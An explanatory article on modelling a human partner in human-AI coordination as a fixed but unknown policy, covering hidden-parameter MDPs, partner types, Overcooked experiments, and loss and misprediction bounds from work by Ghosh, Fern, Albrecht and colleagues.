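# Modelling a human partner as a fixed but unknown policy, and learning to anticipate what the partner will do

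## What does it mean to treat a human partner as a fixed but unknown policy?

Human-AI coordination is the study of AI systems that share a task with a person, for example a robot that helps to carry furniture or a program that plays a cooperative game. Such a system has to choose its actions before it knows how its partner behaves. A common simplification is to assume that the person follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and that this policy stays the same during the interaction. The AI does not know which of many possible policies the person follows and has to work that out from what the person does.

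The simplification concerns only behaviour. *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024), a review of how AI systems model people, similarly uses the word "model" as a convenient way to discuss behaviour, without claiming anything about the mental processes behind it. If a person fetches onions four times in five, the policy represents only that frequency, whether the reason is habit, a plan or the onions being closer.

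### Two cooks who cannot talk

Imagine two strangers with no common language who share a small kitchen and want to serve as much soup as possible. The pot needs one more onion, and the soup will then need a plate. If both cooks go for onions, nobody has a plate ready, and if both go for plates, the soup never starts. Either cook could choose easily if they knew what the other was about to do. After a few rounds, one cook notices that the other nearly always goes for the onions, and starts going for plates without waiting to see. That cook has assumed that the other's habits are stable, estimated them, and planned around them.

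The usual mathematical description of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, list its five parts. The first is a set of *states*. In the kitchen, a state records where both cooks stand, what they are holding and how full the pot is. The second is a set of *actions*, such as stepping left or picking something up. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, and a *reward function* gives the points the agent earns. The fifth part is a *discount factor*, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened before.

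An MDP models only one decision-maker, but the kitchen has two. The next state depends on both the AI's action *a* and the human's action *h*, so the transition function becomes P(s′ | s, a, h), the probability of reaching state s′ from state s when the AI does *a* and the human does *h*. The AI and the human share one reward.

Each candidate policy for the human is a *type*. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a type as a complete specification of behaviour, which takes in the history of the interaction and returns a probability for every available action. An expert can write types by hand, or a program can learn them from earlier partners. In the simplest types, called *memoryless*, the probabilities depend only on the current state. A type need not describe good play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*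 (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and therefore picks up only tomatoes, even where that is not the best way to score.

In one state of the kitchen, both cooks have empty hands and the team needs one onion and one plate. A partner of type A fetches an onion with probability 0.8 and a plate with probability 0.2. A partner of type B fetches an onion with probability 0.3 and a plate with probability 0.7. The AI's goal is to fetch whichever item its partner does not.

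### Folding the partner into the environment

Suppose first that the AI knows its partner's type. The person's next action is then a random event with known odds, much like the chance that a burner fails to light, and the AI can treat it as one more source of chance in the kitchen. Formally, the AI averages over everything the partner might do and weights each possibility by the partner's policy:

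T(s′ | s, a, θ) = Σₕ π(h | s, θ) · P(s′ | s, a, h)

The symbol θ stands for the partner's type, and π(h | s, θ) is the probability that a partner of that type takes action h in state s. Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, use this formula to turn a two-agent problem into a family of one-agent problems, one for each type. The formula averages over the human's actions, weighted by these probabilities, which leaves an ordinary transition function with a single decision-maker. If the reward depends on the human's action, it can be averaged in the same way.

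In the example, let s′ be the state in which the cooks hold one onion and one plate between them, and suppose that fetching never fails. If the AI goes for a plate, the pair reaches s′ exactly when the partner goes for an onion. The sum is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 with type A and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 with type B. If the AI goes for an onion instead, the probability of reaching s′ is 0.2 with type A and 0.7 with type B.

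| AI fetches | Chance of one onion and one plate, type A | Chance of one onion and one plate, type B |
|---|---|---|
| a plate | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| an onion | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Ghosh and colleagues define the *best response* to a known type as the policy with the highest expected discounted reward in that type's own MDP. If reaching s′ earned one point and ended the game, the best response would be to fetch a plate for type A and an onion for type B. In a longer game, the best response also depends on walking distances, whether the cooks block each other's way, and the position each choice leaves the team in.

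In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a model to imitate recorded human play, a method known as behaviour cloning, and made the model's choices part of a game's dynamics. They could then use a standard single-agent learning algorithm to train an AI agent to play with the model. The agent trained with only one human model, so it didn't have to infer which type of partner it had.

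With more than one candidate, the AI still faces a one-player problem, but it does not know which one. The parameter θ contains everything the AI does not know about the partner. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris named the general form of this problem the *hidden-parameter MDP*. They had in mind objects rather than people, such as a bat of unknown weight or length, a cup holding an unknown amount of liquid, or an unfamiliar car. In their model, the parameter is drawn at random at the start of each task and stays fixed until the next task begins. An agent that knew its value would face an ordinary MDP.

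Doshi-Velez and Konidaris contrast the hidden-parameter MDP with the broader class of partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent cannot see the whole state and the hidden part may change from one step to the next. A hidden-parameter MDP is a POMDP whose hidden part stays constant. They point out that this makes inference considerably simpler, since the agent has to identify a fixed value rather than track a changing one. A fixed but unknown partner can be modelled the same way, with the partner's type as the hidden parameter instead of the weight of the bat.

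A partner of unknown type is not the same as an average partner. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) defines a transition function that averages over a population of partners as well as over each partner's actions. If half the population is type A and half is type B, the average partner fetches an onion with probability 0.55. That is the correct forecast for a stranger's first move, but nobody in the population behaves that way, and the difference shows up over time. Suppose the same state occurs five times. A cook who fetched onions 55% of the time would fetch five in a row in about 5% of such runs. A cook who is equally likely to be type A or type B would do so in about 16.5%, nearly always because the cook is type A. One hidden type produces all five actions, so the early ones carry information about the later ones.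 The paper makes the same observation in general terms, noting that the partner's policy links the steps of an episode in a way that can't be seen from any single step. An AI can learn about its partner by watching only because of that link.

### Overcooked, the standard test

Much of the experimental work uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues built for the purpose. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team a shared reward of 20 points. A player has six possible actions: moving in one of four directions, doing nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, each game lasted 400 steps. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so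 the only thing hidden from each is what the other will do.

A shared reward removes any conflict of interest, but it also makes a partner's unexpected choices more harmful. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI plans for the strongest opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, the AI assumes its partner will choose the best option and aims for 8 points, but gets 1, the worst possible result, when the human chooses otherwise. A partner's mistake lowers the reward for both, and lowers it further if the AI's plan relied on the partner not making it.

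Their kitchen example has the same structure as the choice between onion and plate. One soup is ready and a second pot is not yet full. In this situation, the team would do best if the human added the missing onion while the AI served the finished soup. But the human is close to the dishes and seems about to pick one up. An AI that expects optimal play assumes the human will turn round for the onion, so it keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser, and both cooks end up going for a dish.

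Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts that test different parts of the problem. *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily collide. *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a kitchen better suited to one half of the work, so the pair has to divide the work to suit. In *Coordination Ring*, both cooks must travel round a narrow loop, and they get in each other's way if they set off in opposite directions. *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks so that neither can serve a dish alone. In *Counter Circuit*, passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around it, though this is not obvious. Researchers have since added other layouts, including *Distant Tomato* and *Many Orders*, where a partner's preference for certain ingredients matters.

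Agents can score poorly in this game because they coordinate badly or because they cannot cope with unfamiliar positions, such as a plate left on an unexpected counter. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately, each with copies of itself, and then paired agents from different training runs. On Counter Circuit, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with one another. They then repeated the training, starting games from a wide variety of positions, including ones that mismatched pairs tend to get into, and the averages rose to 184 and 140. Most of the apparent failure to coordinate had therefore come from unfamiliar positions. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination between strangers. Their replacement limits how far each cook can see and hides some information, including the recipe,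 from some players.

That harder version remained difficult for about a year and a half. In November 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) reported that coding agents, language models that write a cook's policy as a program and revise it after trial games, had achieved the best scores between independently produced partners on all of that version's six layouts. On one layout, where the pair has to settle on a convention during play, the best earlier method averaged 23 points and programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218. The programs were paired with other programs, so these scores don't show how well they would play with people.

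### From Harsanyi's types to sampled partners

The word "type" comes from game theory. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) analysed games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. Such games seem to lead to an endless regress, in which the first player must guess what the second wants, then what the second believes the first wants, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this by assuming that chance draws each player from a population containing several types. In his example, two firms compete on price. A firm's type consists of its costs, its finances and what it knows about its rival. Each firm knows its own type, and both know the odds of the draw, so a single probability distribution can replace the regress.

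Harsanyi's types describe what a player wants and knows, and the player's conduct follows from reasoning about the game. AI researchers later used types to describe the conduct itself. Such a type explains less, since a list of action probabilities does not show why a partner fetches an onion, but the AI no longer has to assume that its partner reasons well.

Work on computer assistants took an intermediate position. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) describes an assistant that watches a user pursue a goal it cannot see, such as cooking a dish or opening a folder, and chooses actions that reduce the user's effort. In the longer journal version, Fern and colleagues (2014) describe a collection of MDPs, one for each possible goal. In each episode, or run through the task, the assistant faces one of them without knowing which, and the goal stays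 constant until the episode ends. The user's actions depend only on the current state and the goal, and they need not be optimal in any sense.

Three years after the first of those papers, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged the AI community to build agents that can cooperate with teammates they have never met. Researchers now call this setting *ad hoc teamwork*. The paper's opening example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where the bystanders who rush to help don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and don't all speak the same language. In the simplest version of the problem, the teammate plays a fixed strategy, and Stone and colleagues thought the solution was straightforward: learn the strategy and play the best response to it. They added that the analysis can become intricate if the teammate adapts too.

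Current papers often build the assumption of a fixed partner policy into training. Ahmad and colleagues, working in Overcooked, draw a partner at random from a population of pretrained policies at the start of an episode and keep that policy fixed until the episode ends. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, draw whole teams this way, with a varying number of teammates outside the AI's control. Other papers treat a fixed partner as one case among several. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) starts from a two-player hidden-parameter MDP whose parameter may change during an episode, and obtains an ordinary MDP by holding that parameter constant.

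Few of these researchers believe that people follow a literally fixed policy. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) acknowledges that humans are not static policies and adapt to their partners over time. It defends the assumption only for first encounters, arguing that a new player arrives with fairly settled mental shortcuts and physical limits.

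## Why is the simplification useful?

Researchers accept this inexact description of people because it makes the AI's problem much easier. If the partner's policy is assumed to be fixed, the AI only has to plan its own actions. It can also consider only a manageable set of possible partners, and use the partner's past actions as evidence about what the partner will do next.

### One planner instead of two

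Planning for a team is hard when its members have different information, because each member's best action depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they have seen. The usual model is the decentralized POMDP, in which several agents share a reward but each acts on its own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning for two or more such agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) adds that in practice the time needed may be doubly exponential, with an exponent that itself grows exponentially.

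If the partner's policy is fixed, only one agent has to plan. If the partner's type is known, the remaining problem is an MDP, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. If the type is unknown, the remaining problem is a single-agent POMDP. Over a limited number of steps, this is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with polynomial memory but probably not in polynomial time. These are worst-case results, and some two-player problems are easier than the general one.

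Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used this reduction to train an assistant for Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Only the human knows which of more than 10^400 possible houses to build. The researchers fixed a model of the human player, so the assistant was the only learner. An assistant trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, built only about 7% of the house, even after several adjustments. The researchers suspected that PPO could not learn both to guess the house and to act on the guess from one noisy reward signal. Their own algorithm learns to predict the house and the human's next action separately, then uses both predictions to search through possible future moves. Its assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human model's building actions from about 200 to 158.

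They then trained an assistant with a more realistic human model and tested it with people. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with its help than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. A fixed partner model can also be complex. In the same project, models that used earlier moves predicted real players better than models without memory.

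### A set of partners small enough to search

*Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020) tests its methods in a game on a grid of 25 squares, where each of two players has five actions. A state is the pair of players' positions, so there are 625 states. Even if the partner always takes the same action in the same state, there are 5^625 possible policies, a number with 437 digits. If the partner can also act randomly or remember earlier moves, there are infinitely many. An AI that considered all of these policies equally likely would learn almost nothing useful from watching, because seeing the partner act in one state would not help it predict the partner's actions in any other.

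Ghosh and colleagues instead describe each partner with two numbers, the values the partner places on two kinds of fruit. Those numbers determine the partner's behaviour everywhere on the grid, so when the AI sees the partner walk towards one fruit, it also learns something about how the partner will move from unvisited squares.

An action is informative only if some types are more likely to take it than others. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which studies robots that help a person whose goal they don't know, makes the general point that the robot's change of belief depends on the person's whole policy, because the policy determines the probability of the observed action under each goal. In the kitchen example, type A fetches an onion with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.3, so seeing the partner fetch one multiplies the odds of type A by 8/3. If both types fetched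 onions equally often, seeing this would leave the odds unchanged. If the partner switched policies after every round, it would be evidence about a policy the partner no longer used.

### The cost of never adapting

Ghosh and colleagues call their family of one-player problems a *parametric MDP*. The partner's type θ affects both the transition probabilities and the rewards, because the AI is supposed to serve the partner's preferences. During training, the AI can practise with some of the types and see its rewards. After deployment, it sees an unknown partner's actions but no rewards, so it can't simply try actions and keep the ones that earn high rewards.

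Suppose the AI must choose one memoryless policy for all partners. The policy's shortfall for each type of partner is the reward of the best response to that type minus the reward of the chosen policy. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the largest shortfall across types can be arbitrarily large, even for the policy that minimizes it.

The example in the longer version of the paper, by Ghosh and colleagues, has two actions and two partner types. Type 1 always takes action 1 and type 2 always takes action 2. The game starts in a state called "gold", which gives one point per step, and stays there while the AI and its partner choose the same action. The first mismatch moves them permanently to a state called "end", which gives no points. An AI that knows the type always matches and earns 1/(1 − γ) points, where γ is the discount factor. A memoryless AI can't use what it has seen, so it must choose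 action 1 with the same probability every time. The best probability is one half, which earns 1/(1 − γ/2) points, less than 2 for any γ.

An adaptive AI does better here but can still fail. It has to choose its first action before it knows its partner's type, and half the time that choice ends the game. If the game continues, the AI knows the type and can match its partner from then on.

| Discount factor | AI knows the type | Memoryless AI | Adaptive AI |
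|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.0 | 50.5 |

The adaptive AI's shortfall therefore also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, which makes this a weak argument for adaptation. The argument is much stronger if a mismatch loses only that step's point and the game continues. With γ = 0.9, the memoryless AI then averages 5 points out of a possible 10, and the adaptive AI averages 9.5. The adaptive AI's expected shortfall stays at half a point for any γ. How much an AI gains by learning about its partner depends heavily on whether it can recover from an early mistake.

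Both versions assume a partner who never switches actions and does not respond to the AI. In the forgiving version, if the partner were willing to follow the AI's lead, most of the difficulty would disappear, because the AI could pick either action and keep to it.

### The cost of a slightly wrong estimate

An adaptive AI still has to work with an imperfect estimate of its partner. Suppose the true type is θ, the estimate is θ̂, and the distance between them is at most ε. The AI plays the best response to θ̂. Ghosh and colleagues give this bound on the reward it loses compared with the best response to θ:

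loss ≤ ε · α · r / (1 − γ) + I · √(2βε) · r / (1 − γ)²

Here r is the largest possible reward per step. The constant α limits how fast rewards change as the type changes, so if α is small, similar partners want similar things. The constant β limits how fast the partner's action probabilities change as the type changes. The partner's *influence*, I, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the partner's choice of action can alter the probabilities of the next state. If I is 0, a wrong forecast of the partner's actions does no harm, and only errors about rewards matter.

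The reward term is divided by 1 − γ because the AI can misjudge the reward at every step. The behaviour term is divided by (1 − γ)² because a wrong forecast can occur at every step and can also worsen every later step. The proof measures the difference between two policies by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Converting that measure into a difference between probabilities introduces the square root.

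With γ = 0.9, r = 1, α = β = 1, I = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the reward term is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and the behaviour term is 0.5 × √0.02 / 0.01, or about 7.1. The best possible total reward is 10, so even when the estimate is off by only 0.01, the bound guarantees only that the AI loses no more than about 7.2 of it. At ε = 0.02 the behaviour term alone reaches 10, and the bound no longer limits the loss. Making the estimate a hundred times more accurate shrinks the behaviour term only tenfold. The bound shows that the loss goes to zero as the estimate improves, but it is too loose to predict how large the loss will be.

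The reward term should also be twice as large. The proof compares one policy in two MDPs, but the theorem compares two policies, so it needs that comparison twice. For example, suppose the true values of two actions are 0.51 and 0.49, and the AI estimates both at 0.50. Each estimate is off by only 0.01, but an AI that picks the worse action loses 0.02 per step. With the numbers above, the correction adds only 0.1 to the bound.

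The proof relies on the partner's policy being fixed. Each type must define an MDP, so the partner's action probabilities must stay the same indefinitely and depend only on the current state, not on what the AI did earlier. The bound holds however the AI arrived at its estimate, but it assumes that the AI keeps playing the best response to that estimate from then on. It therefore doesn't limit what the AI loses while it is still learning.

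### Adapting to 441 simulated partners

Ghosh and colleagues built two adaptive methods. *AdaptPool* computes a best response to each of a set of training types before deployment. When it meets a new partner, it estimates the partner's type, finds the nearest training type and plays the stored response. The loss bound applies, with ε equal to the estimation error plus the distance to the nearest training type, so a denser pool gives a better guarantee. *AdaptDQN* replaces the pool with a neural network that takes the current state and the estimated type as input and returns a value for each action. It has no comparable guarantee, but it is easier to use when there are too many types to store a response for each.

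In the test game, the AI helps its partner gather fruit while keeping out of the way. Each of the two kinds of fruit has a value between −1 and +1. The AI loses 5 points for standing on the partner's square and 2 for standing next to it. The partner moves as if the AI were not there. Ghosh and colleagues varied both fruit values in steps of 0.1, which gave 21 × 21 = 441 partner types.

Both adaptive methods did much better in the worst case than three policies that never adapt. Two of those three were chosen as the best single policy for all partners, one by worst-case performance and the other by average performance. With either one, the AI avoided the partner and both kinds of fruit, which is safe but doesn't help a partner who likes fruit. A pool that covered the types more densely also did better than a sparser one, as expected from the bound.

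The AI estimated the fruit values from the partner's movements, and for some partners the estimate was still far from the truth after 1,000 episodes. This usually happened when different fruit values produced the same behaviour. For example, a partner who mildly dislikes both fruits and one who strongly dislikes both may move in much the same way, in which case the AI can't tell them apart however long it watches. The adaptive methods still beat the alternatives in these cases, because a type that behaves like the true one gives good forecasts of the partner's moves. But that type may have the wrong rewards, so the AI can forecast every move and still be unsure how much the partner would mind being handed a fruit.

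Episodes lasted 500 steps, and the AI revised its estimate only at the end of each. A simulated partner can hold a policy fixed for half a million steps, far longer than we would expect of a person. Ghosh and colleagues note that their guarantees do not directly cover people whose behaviour changes, though they expect some robustness because the AI keeps updating its estimate.

### Why perfect assistance is still hard to compute

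In Fern and colleagues' model, the *hidden-goal MDP*, the user and the assistant take turns to act, and the fixed unknown is the user's goal. Fern and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, keeping the goal constant during an episode doesn't make the problem much easier than a general POMDP. Deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if all actions are deterministic.

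The proof starts from a logic puzzle already known to be PSPACE-complete. The puzzle has a list of conditions, each of the form "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₃ is true". Two players take turns setting the variables to true or false, and the problem is to decide whether the second player can make every condition true, whatever the first player does.

Fern and colleagues turn the puzzle into an assistance problem. The user secretly picks one of the conditions at random as the goal and sets the first player's variables by tossing a coin. The assistant sets the remaining variables and earns one point if the secret condition is true at the end. Because the coin tosses reveal nothing about which condition the user picked, the assistant can be certain of the point only if it has a strategy that satisfies every condition for every sequence of tosses. A program that could always compute the best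 assistance could also solve every puzzle of this kind.

The assistant in this proof knows the user's fixed, memoryless policy completely, but this doesn't help because the user's actions carry no information about the goal until it is too late to use it. Fern and colleagues call such problems pathological compared with realistic ones, where a user's first few actions often reveal the goal. They therefore looked for a narrower class of problems in which a simple assistant could do well.

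### Each wrong guess rules out half the possibilities

In the narrower class, the assistant has a *helper action* for each action of the user. For example, it might open a door for the user or offer a shortcut to a folder. If the user takes the matching action, the team earns one point. Fern and colleagues assume that the user is competent without help, always accepts help that suits the goal, and loses nothing when the help is unsuitable. A misprediction is a step at which the user does not accept the helper action, which would never happen if the assistant knew the goal.

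Exact planning is still PSPACE-complete here if the environment is random, but a simple rule has a strong guarantee. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the user has done so far. For each helper action, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which the user would accept that action, then offers the action with the highest total.

Every misprediction at least halves the total prior probability of the goals on the list. To see why, call that total *m*, and suppose the assistant offers action *h* but the user does *b* instead.

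- If the goals that suit *h* add up to less than *m*/2, then so do the goals that suit *b*, because the assistant offered the action with the highest total. Only goals that suit *b* stay on the list.
- If the goals that suit *h* add up to *m*/2 or more, all of them leave the list, because a user with any of those goals would have accepted *h*. At most *m*/2 remains.

The total starts at 1, so after *n* mispredictions it is at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal never leaves the list, so its prior probability *p* is also at most 1/2ⁿ, which means *n* is at most log₂(1/*p*). Averaging this bound over all goals gives Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*), the *entropy* of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The expected number of mispredictions in an episode is at most this entropy, however long the episode lasts.

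With eight equally likely goals, the assistant mispredicts at most log₂ 8 = 3 times, as the list can shrink from eight goals to four, then two, then one. A cook might instead make a favourite dish 90% of the time and each of seven others with probability 1/70. The entropy is then 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 70, or about 0.75, so the assistant expects less than one misprediction. It never mispredicts when the cook makes the favourite, because a misprediction would require a prior of one half or less. When the cook makes one of the other dishes, it mispredicts at most three times. The first misprediction rules out the favourite and leaves at most seven equally likely dishes, the second leaves at most three, and the third leaves one. An assistant that treated all eight dishes as equally likely would also mispredict at most three times, but it could do so even when the cook makes the favourite.

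Fern and colleagues also showed that no assistant can do much better in general. They constructed a case with N equally likely goals in which every assistant makes at least ½ log₂ N mispredictions on average, or 1.5 with eight goals. They left open how much of the gap between 1.5 and 3 could be closed.

This proof allows the user's behaviour to vary more than the one about estimation errors does. The goal must stay the same throughout the episode, since otherwise the assistant might rule out a goal that the user later adopts. The assistant must also know which actions suit each goal. But the proof doesn't depend on the user's exact action probabilities, so a user with two acceptable routes to a door could favour the left one in the morning and the right one in the afternoon, and the bound would still hold. The user may even react to the assistant, as long as they accept suitable help.

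However, if the user slips even once and does something that doesn't suit the true goal, the assistant permanently rules that goal out. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010), which contains an earlier version of the proof, describes the results as limited to unobtrusive help for a competent user.

### A starting guess about the user

For their working assistants, Fern and colleagues replaced the list of surviving goals with probabilities. After each action, the assistant multiplies the probability of every goal by the chance that a user with that goal would have taken the action, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A single mistake by the user then lowers the probability of the true goal without ruling it out. This method requires an estimate of the user's policy for every goal, and a new assistant has too little data about the user to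 make one.

The assistant's initial estimate of what the user will do assumes that people are nearly rational. A planning algorithm first calculates the value Q of each action for a user who has no assistant. The estimate then makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(KQ), so better actions are more likely and a larger K means fewer mistakes. The assistant treats this estimate as a certain number of actions already seen, and adds the real ones as they come in. If it starts with ten actions, seven to the left and three to the right, and the user then goes right ten times, the counts become 7 and 13, and the estimated probability of going right rises from 0.3 to 0.65. Counting old and new actions equally makes sense only if the user's habits are stable from one episode to the next.

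Twelve computer science graduate students tried the assistants in two games. In the first, they walked across a grid to fetch wood, food or gold and had to open a door at every step, while the assistant tried to open the right door first. Two versions of the assistant reduced the number of user actions by 55% and 51%. Opening doors at random would have reduced it by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have reduced it by 78%. In the second game, the students cooked one of eight dishes while the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients, which cut user actions by 64% and 54%. The misprediction bound doesn't apply to the cooking game, because the user could not ignore what the assistant did.

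Fern and colleagues measured these savings against the fewest actions a perfect player would need alone. Since real players take detours, the figures probably understate the benefit. The assistants chose actions with quick rules that looked only a short way ahead. In simulations of the door game, a deeper search raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but each decision took about 80 times as long. So the hardness result had little practical effect in these games, where the user's movements soon revealed the goal.

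Another test used records of 810 requests to open or save a file across 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions after every click. A simulated user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 for an existing tool that made only one set of suggestions.

In the door game, some students took the same path to a goal whatever the assistant did, while others changed course when a door opened. Fern and colleagues assume in their general model that users are oblivious to the assistant, which describes the first group better than the second.

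## What exactly is assumed to stay the same?

Researchers use "fixed" in at least four senses, and the same partner can be fixed in some but not in others. For example, suppose a human cook plays two games with the same AI cook. On Monday, when both have empty hands and the team needs one onion and one plate, the human fetches the onion 80% of the time. During that game, the human notices that the AI keeps going for onions too. On Tuesday, in exactly the same state, the human fetches the onion only 40% of the time.

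| What stays the same | Is the cook fixed? |
|---|---|
| The probability of each action in each state | No |
| The rule that turns the whole history into action probabilities | Yes, if the cook's rule was always to switch after seeing the AI fetch onions |
| The type, until the episode ends | Yes, because the change came between two games |
| The goal | Yes, if the cook wanted to serve soup on both days |

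### Four meanings of "fixed"

The strictest assumption is that the partner follows a memoryless policy that never changes. Albrecht and Stone give this as the usual example of a fixed agent, and say early modelling methods assumed it to avoid tracking changes in behaviour. A memoryless partner can act at random and behave differently in different states. But the probability of each action in a given state must stay the same, which excludes a cook who learns the layout, gets tired, or starts to avoid a corner where the AI once blocked the way.

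*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) uses a much looser meaning. It places no restriction on how a type uses the history of the interaction, and explicitly includes behaviour that learns and changes over time. Only the underlying rule has to stay the same. For example, a student's answers may improve every week while their way of learning from mistakes does not change.

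Other work keeps the type constant only within an episode. Wang and colleagues, for example, draw a new team for each episode, so the AI can use what it sees early in an episode later in that episode, but it has to start again with the next team. Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, kept each simulated partner's fruit values constant for up to 1,000 episodes, so their AI could keep using its estimate from one episode to the next.

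Albrecht and colleagues also consider partners who draw a new type at every step. An earlier experiment with human players used this model to let a person move between several simple types, which avoided having to define one complex type that contained them all. But a partner who redraws at every step can also be described as having one fixed type. If a cook becomes type A or type B with equal probability at each step, the chance that the cook fetches an onion is 0.55 every time, whatever happened before, so a single memoryless policy describes the same behaviour.

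Finally, the AI may assume that the partner's goal stays the same. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that assume the partner is maximizing some unknown utility function, a numerical measure of what the partner wants. The AI estimates this function from the partner's actions, then predicts that the partner will take whichever action maximizes it. A cook with a fixed goal can fetch an onion on Monday and a plate on Tuesday, because the best way to serve soup depends on what the AI is doing. But the AI has to assume that the partner pursues the goal competently. Early work on games such as checkers described an opponent by a utility function and the number of moves the opponent looked ahead. If both are fixed, the opponent can respond to new positions but can't become a better player.

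### An assumption that excludes almost nobody

If types may depend on history, almost anyone has one. A type is then a list of the probabilities that the person will take each possible action after each possible history. It can describe a learner, a cook who tires (since the history shows how long the game has lasted) or someone who bears a grudge. Even if a cook plays badly because of a poor night's sleep the AI doesn't know about, each action still has some probability given what the AI has seen. The history does have to go back to the first meeting, because an AI that forgets Monday's game can't use it to explain Tuesday's behaviour.

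In this form, the assumption puts almost no constraint on how people behave. Watching one person could hardly refute it, because each complete history occurs only once. The assumption becomes informative when researchers limit the candidate types, because that limit is a claim about how people behave.

If there is no limit on how much history the partner's choice can depend on, the AI has far too much to learn. Albrecht and Stone point out that if the choice depends on the last *n* observations, and each observation can take *m* values, the AI may need up to *mⁿ* sets of action probabilities. Suppose the AI distinguishes 100 situations in the kitchen. For a memoryless partner it needs 100 sets of probabilities, and in a game of 400 steps it sees each situation four times on average. If the partner's choice depends on the last three situations, there are up to a million combinations, and seeing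 each one once would take at least 2,500 games.

A history-dependent partner also makes planning harder. The AI can still treat the partner as part of the environment, but the state must then include everything the partner might be reacting to. In Overcooked, each of the two cooks has six actions, so there are 36 possible pairs of actions at each step and 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible sequences over ten steps.

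However long the AI watches, it cannot determine the partner's type from behaviour alone. For every history-dependent type, there is another that would have behaved identically so far but will behave differently from the next step on. The AI's observations fit both equally well, so it has to rely on its initial view of which is more plausible. Albrecht and colleagues prove that standard updating will still eventually make the AI's predictions as accurate as one likes, provided that the partner keeps one type, that type is on the AI's list, and the AI gave every type on the list some initial probability. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

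One compromise is to let the partner's behaviour depend on a few features of the history, such as the time played so far or how often the AI has got in the way. Albrecht and Stone warn that the AI's predictions can be very unreliable if it doesn't know which features matter and can't recover them from the history.

### A partner who may never forgive

An example by Albrecht and colleagues tests this argument. Two players repeatedly choose between actions C and D, which usually stand for "cooperate" and "defect" in such games. The partner plays C after any round in which the AI played C. If the AI plays D, the partner will play D forever with probability λ. The AI initially considers two candidate types equally likely, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.5.

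This partner follows a fixed rule, but a memoryless model can't represent it. After 50 rounds of C and 50 of D, such a model would estimate the chance of C as one half, when it is zero. Adding the AI's latest move to the state would not help, because once the partner has switched to D, it keeps playing D even if the AI goes back to C.

Even if the AI's list contains the right two types, the AI can't safely find out which one it has met. As long as it plays C, both types behave identically and its belief stays at 50:50. It can learn more only by playing D, which has a 30% chance, averaged over the two types, of ending cooperation for good. If that happens, the probability of the less forgiving type rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and stays there, because both types then play D whatever the AI does. If the partner instead plays C after the first D, the probability of the more forgiving type rises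 to 0.9/1.4, or 64%.

The prediction theorem holds throughout. The AI correctly predicts D in every round after the break, but by then the prediction is of little use.

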